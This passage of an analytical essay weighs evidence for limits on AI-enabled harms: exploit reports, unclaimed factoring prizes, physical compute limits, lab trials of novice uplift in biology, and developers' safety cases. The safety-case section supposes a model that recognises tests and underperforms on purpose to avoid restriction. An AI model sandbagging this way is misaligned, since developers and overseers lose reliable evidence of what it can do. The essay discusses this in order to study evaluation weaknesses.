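Skilled attackers also choose their targets and have good reason to avoid decoys. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. That is far from mass exploitation, but it is serious harm that a count of ordinary websites would miss. Early reports could also overstate the harm. Sophos announced a successful attack and then retracted the claim, and Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

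The best reason for caution is an unused attack built by the security company Trail of Bits. Its chief executive, Dan Guido, said it worked on standard production servers under normal load, but the company kept it private. So an attack much stronger than those in circulation existed in October, even though ordinary websites showed no sign of it. The absence of successful attacks shows only how far people have used an ability, which may be much less than the ability allows.

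It was also only one episode. Even if every such disclosure had an even chance of leading to mass exploitation, one that did not would be unsurprising. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking in December whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

### Prizes that nobody has claimed

An unclaimed prize is a similar kind of evidence, and its strength is better known. From 2001 to 2007, RSA Laboratories offered prizes for splitting eight large numbers into their prime factors. Much of the world's encryption relies on this problem being difficult. The prizes rose from $10,000 for the smallest number to $200,000 for the largest. Researchers claimed the prizes for the two smallest numbers, and the other six were unclaimed when the contest ended.

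The numbers were increasingly hard to factor, so the contest showed roughly the limit of what researchers could do. That limit later moved, and by 2012 teams had factored the next two numbers with no prize on offer.

A prize also attracts only people who would rather have the money than keep their method secret. A spy agency that could factor the largest number might gain far more by reading other countries' messages. An unclaimed prize is therefore reasonable evidence about what researchers who publish can do, but weak evidence about attackers who keep their methods secret.

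Developers could avoid this problem for their own models by running them against a graded set of targets and recording every attempt. They would then know how many serious attempts had failed, which nobody knows for mass-casualty attacks. The result would apply only to the models and methods they tested.

### How soon would physics stop anything?

Physics limits computation, just as the strength of rock limits shaking at Yucca Mountain. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Present AI chips perform a few trillion arithmetic operations per joule. Even if every operation had to erase 1,000 bits, Landauer's limit would allow roughly 100,000 times as many operations per joule. Some computers designed to erase very little could in principle exceed that.

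A limit 100,000 times above current practice is valid, but it rules out hardly any of the claims people make about AI. The limit on shaking at Yucca Mountain was much more useful because the calculated hazard was well above it.

Chip production and electricity supply set tighter limits on how much computing an AI project can use. But companies keep expanding both, so these limits keep rising.

Limits on chips and power are more useful for judging when something could happen than whether it can. Suppose a forecast depends on a project having 1,000 times as much computing power as today's largest. If the computing power of the largest projects doubled every year, reaching that level would take about ten years. Growth at that pace would be good evidence against the forecast coming true next year, but no evidence against it coming true in the late 2030s.

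They also apply only to hazards that need more computing power. Better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, and some harms, such as the PHP attacks, need only existing models.

### Novices in the laboratory

Researchers have directly measured one practical bottleneck, laboratory skill. Many people doubt that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. If they are right, a lack of skill limits the hazard however much information the models contain.

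*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory of whether LLMs help novices with biology tasks. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The team told them the goals but not which methods or materials to use.

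The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was added on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The safety filters for dangerous requests were off.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
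|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but participants with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

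The top of that range is similar to the upper limit that a standing rock puts on past shaking. It is evidence against any claim that mid-2025 models made novices, say, five times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The trial's results also went against the predictions of specialists and experienced forecasters, who had expected 27% of those with language models to finish the core tasks, compared with 12% of the others.

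So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

A low success rate for one novice doesn't necessarily put a low limit on the hazard either. If 60 novices each independently have a 5% chance of finishing, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. A real attempt would be harder than the trial, though, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

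### Why computer tests give larger effects

Language models make much more difference on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems of this kind, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about a 3.4-fold increase. The sometimes larger figure in the paper, 4.16 times the accuracy, is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with models scored 28% and those without scored 5%.

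*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares these studies with earlier ones. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A 2024 trial with 30 experts found no significant benefit from Claude 3. Two laboratory studies in 2025 had only eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of a benefit, and the other favoured the group with AI but was too small to be conclusive. A controlled trial of two 2025 models found a larger effect, with ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

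The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from such results that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, a limit based on novices would be too low for the people most likely to succeed.

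The choice of comparison can also hide how much a model helps. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, some using its new model, Beam, and others using an existing one, Kimi K3. This measures how much Beam adds to what was already available. If both models helped a great deal, the trial would show no difference, although the hazard would be much higher than without either. The trial was too small for statistical significance and included no laboratory work.

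### Did their hands fail, or the advice?

Hong and colleagues' results seem to support the idea that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) challenged this in November with a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND.

In the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people with language models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, so most appeared to have failed at the lab work. But many had requested several pieces and, according to their notebooks, used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and the success rate among them was 41%.

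That figure is an upper bound, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because participants who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench. Still, much of what looked like poor manual skill was bad advice, or a failure to get good advice out of the models. This matters for any limit based on the trial, because a model's advice can improve with the next release, while manual skill may improve slowly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025.

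Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people use "tacit knowledge" to describe very different skills. A beginner can learn to use a pipette or keep a sample sterile within days or weeks, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes can take years. They think the simplest routes to causing harm need only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have.

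Their argument is strongest for those basic skills. Over half of the trial's participants succeeded at cell culture without any AI, which surprised the team. But only about 1 in 15 of the same group finished all three core tasks in eight weeks, so learning each skill quickly doesn't guarantee that someone can complete the work.

### When a model fails its test

Developers use similar evidence about the models themselves in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model can't do what the harm would require, so the harm would not happen even without other safeguards.

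The argument assumes that a model with the dangerous ability would have shown it in testing. Otherwise, failing the test is not good evidence that the model lacks the ability, just as a standing rock is not good evidence against strong past shaking unless we know how easily the rock would topple.

Suppose a capable model has a 95% chance of passing a test and an incapable one always fails. If a developer initially thinks the two are equally likely, a failed test lowers the probability that the model is capable to about 5%.

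A model that can recognise a test may underperform on purpose, for instance because a good result would lead the developer to restrict it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capable model would do this. The same failed test then leaves a 34% probability that the model is capable. If such a model underperforms in every test it recognises, no number of failed tests would take that probability below 33%. Similarly, if two balanced rocks would always fall together, finding both standing is no stronger evidence against past shaking than finding one.

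Developers can reduce the uncertainty by making tests harder to distinguish from real use, or by training the model on the task to bring out any hidden ability. Outsiders usually have to trust the developer about how well these measures work. A passed test doesn't have this weakness, because a model can't fake a correct answer to a hard problem.

An argument based on what a model cannot do also goes out of date when someone connects the model to new tools, trains it further, or finds better ways to question it. Even if the model is unchanged, a test with unskilled users may miss what skilled users could do with it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture, so lack of use does not explain the results for that task.

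### Will the bottlenecks last?

Skeptics of alarming estimates point out that an attacker has to complete every step, so success still depends on the hard steps even if AI removes the easy ones. If physical work takes 80% of a project's time, a model that did all the rest instantly would shorten the project by only a fifth.

Experience in ordinary science supports this view. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The forecasts for the 2025 trial are further evidence that people who reason from a model's test scores can expect too much of it in practice.

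One argument that the limits are eroding is that earlier ones disappeared quickly. The PHP bugs seemed impossible to exploit in 2024, but two years later a small team using AI had working attacks. AI advice on laboratory work has also improved. The biosecurity review cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

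OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that involve interpreting raw results from routine experiments. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and describes where the models still fall short. Working out what went wrong in an experiment is one of the skills that used to require an expert at the bench.

Both sides have good evidence, but about different questions. The trial is a fair test of claims about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, and it counts against the more alarming of those claims. It is much weaker evidence about late 2026, because the models changed while the laboratory tasks stayed the same. Evidence from a rock near a fault can stay strong for thousands of years, but evidence of a limit on what AI can do may lose much of its force within a year.

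Researchers could update the limit by repeating the trial with current models. If 6.6% of people finish without AI, as in 2025, the trial would need about 700 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the 5% significance level. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Their results appeared six months after the last session, when newer models were already in use.
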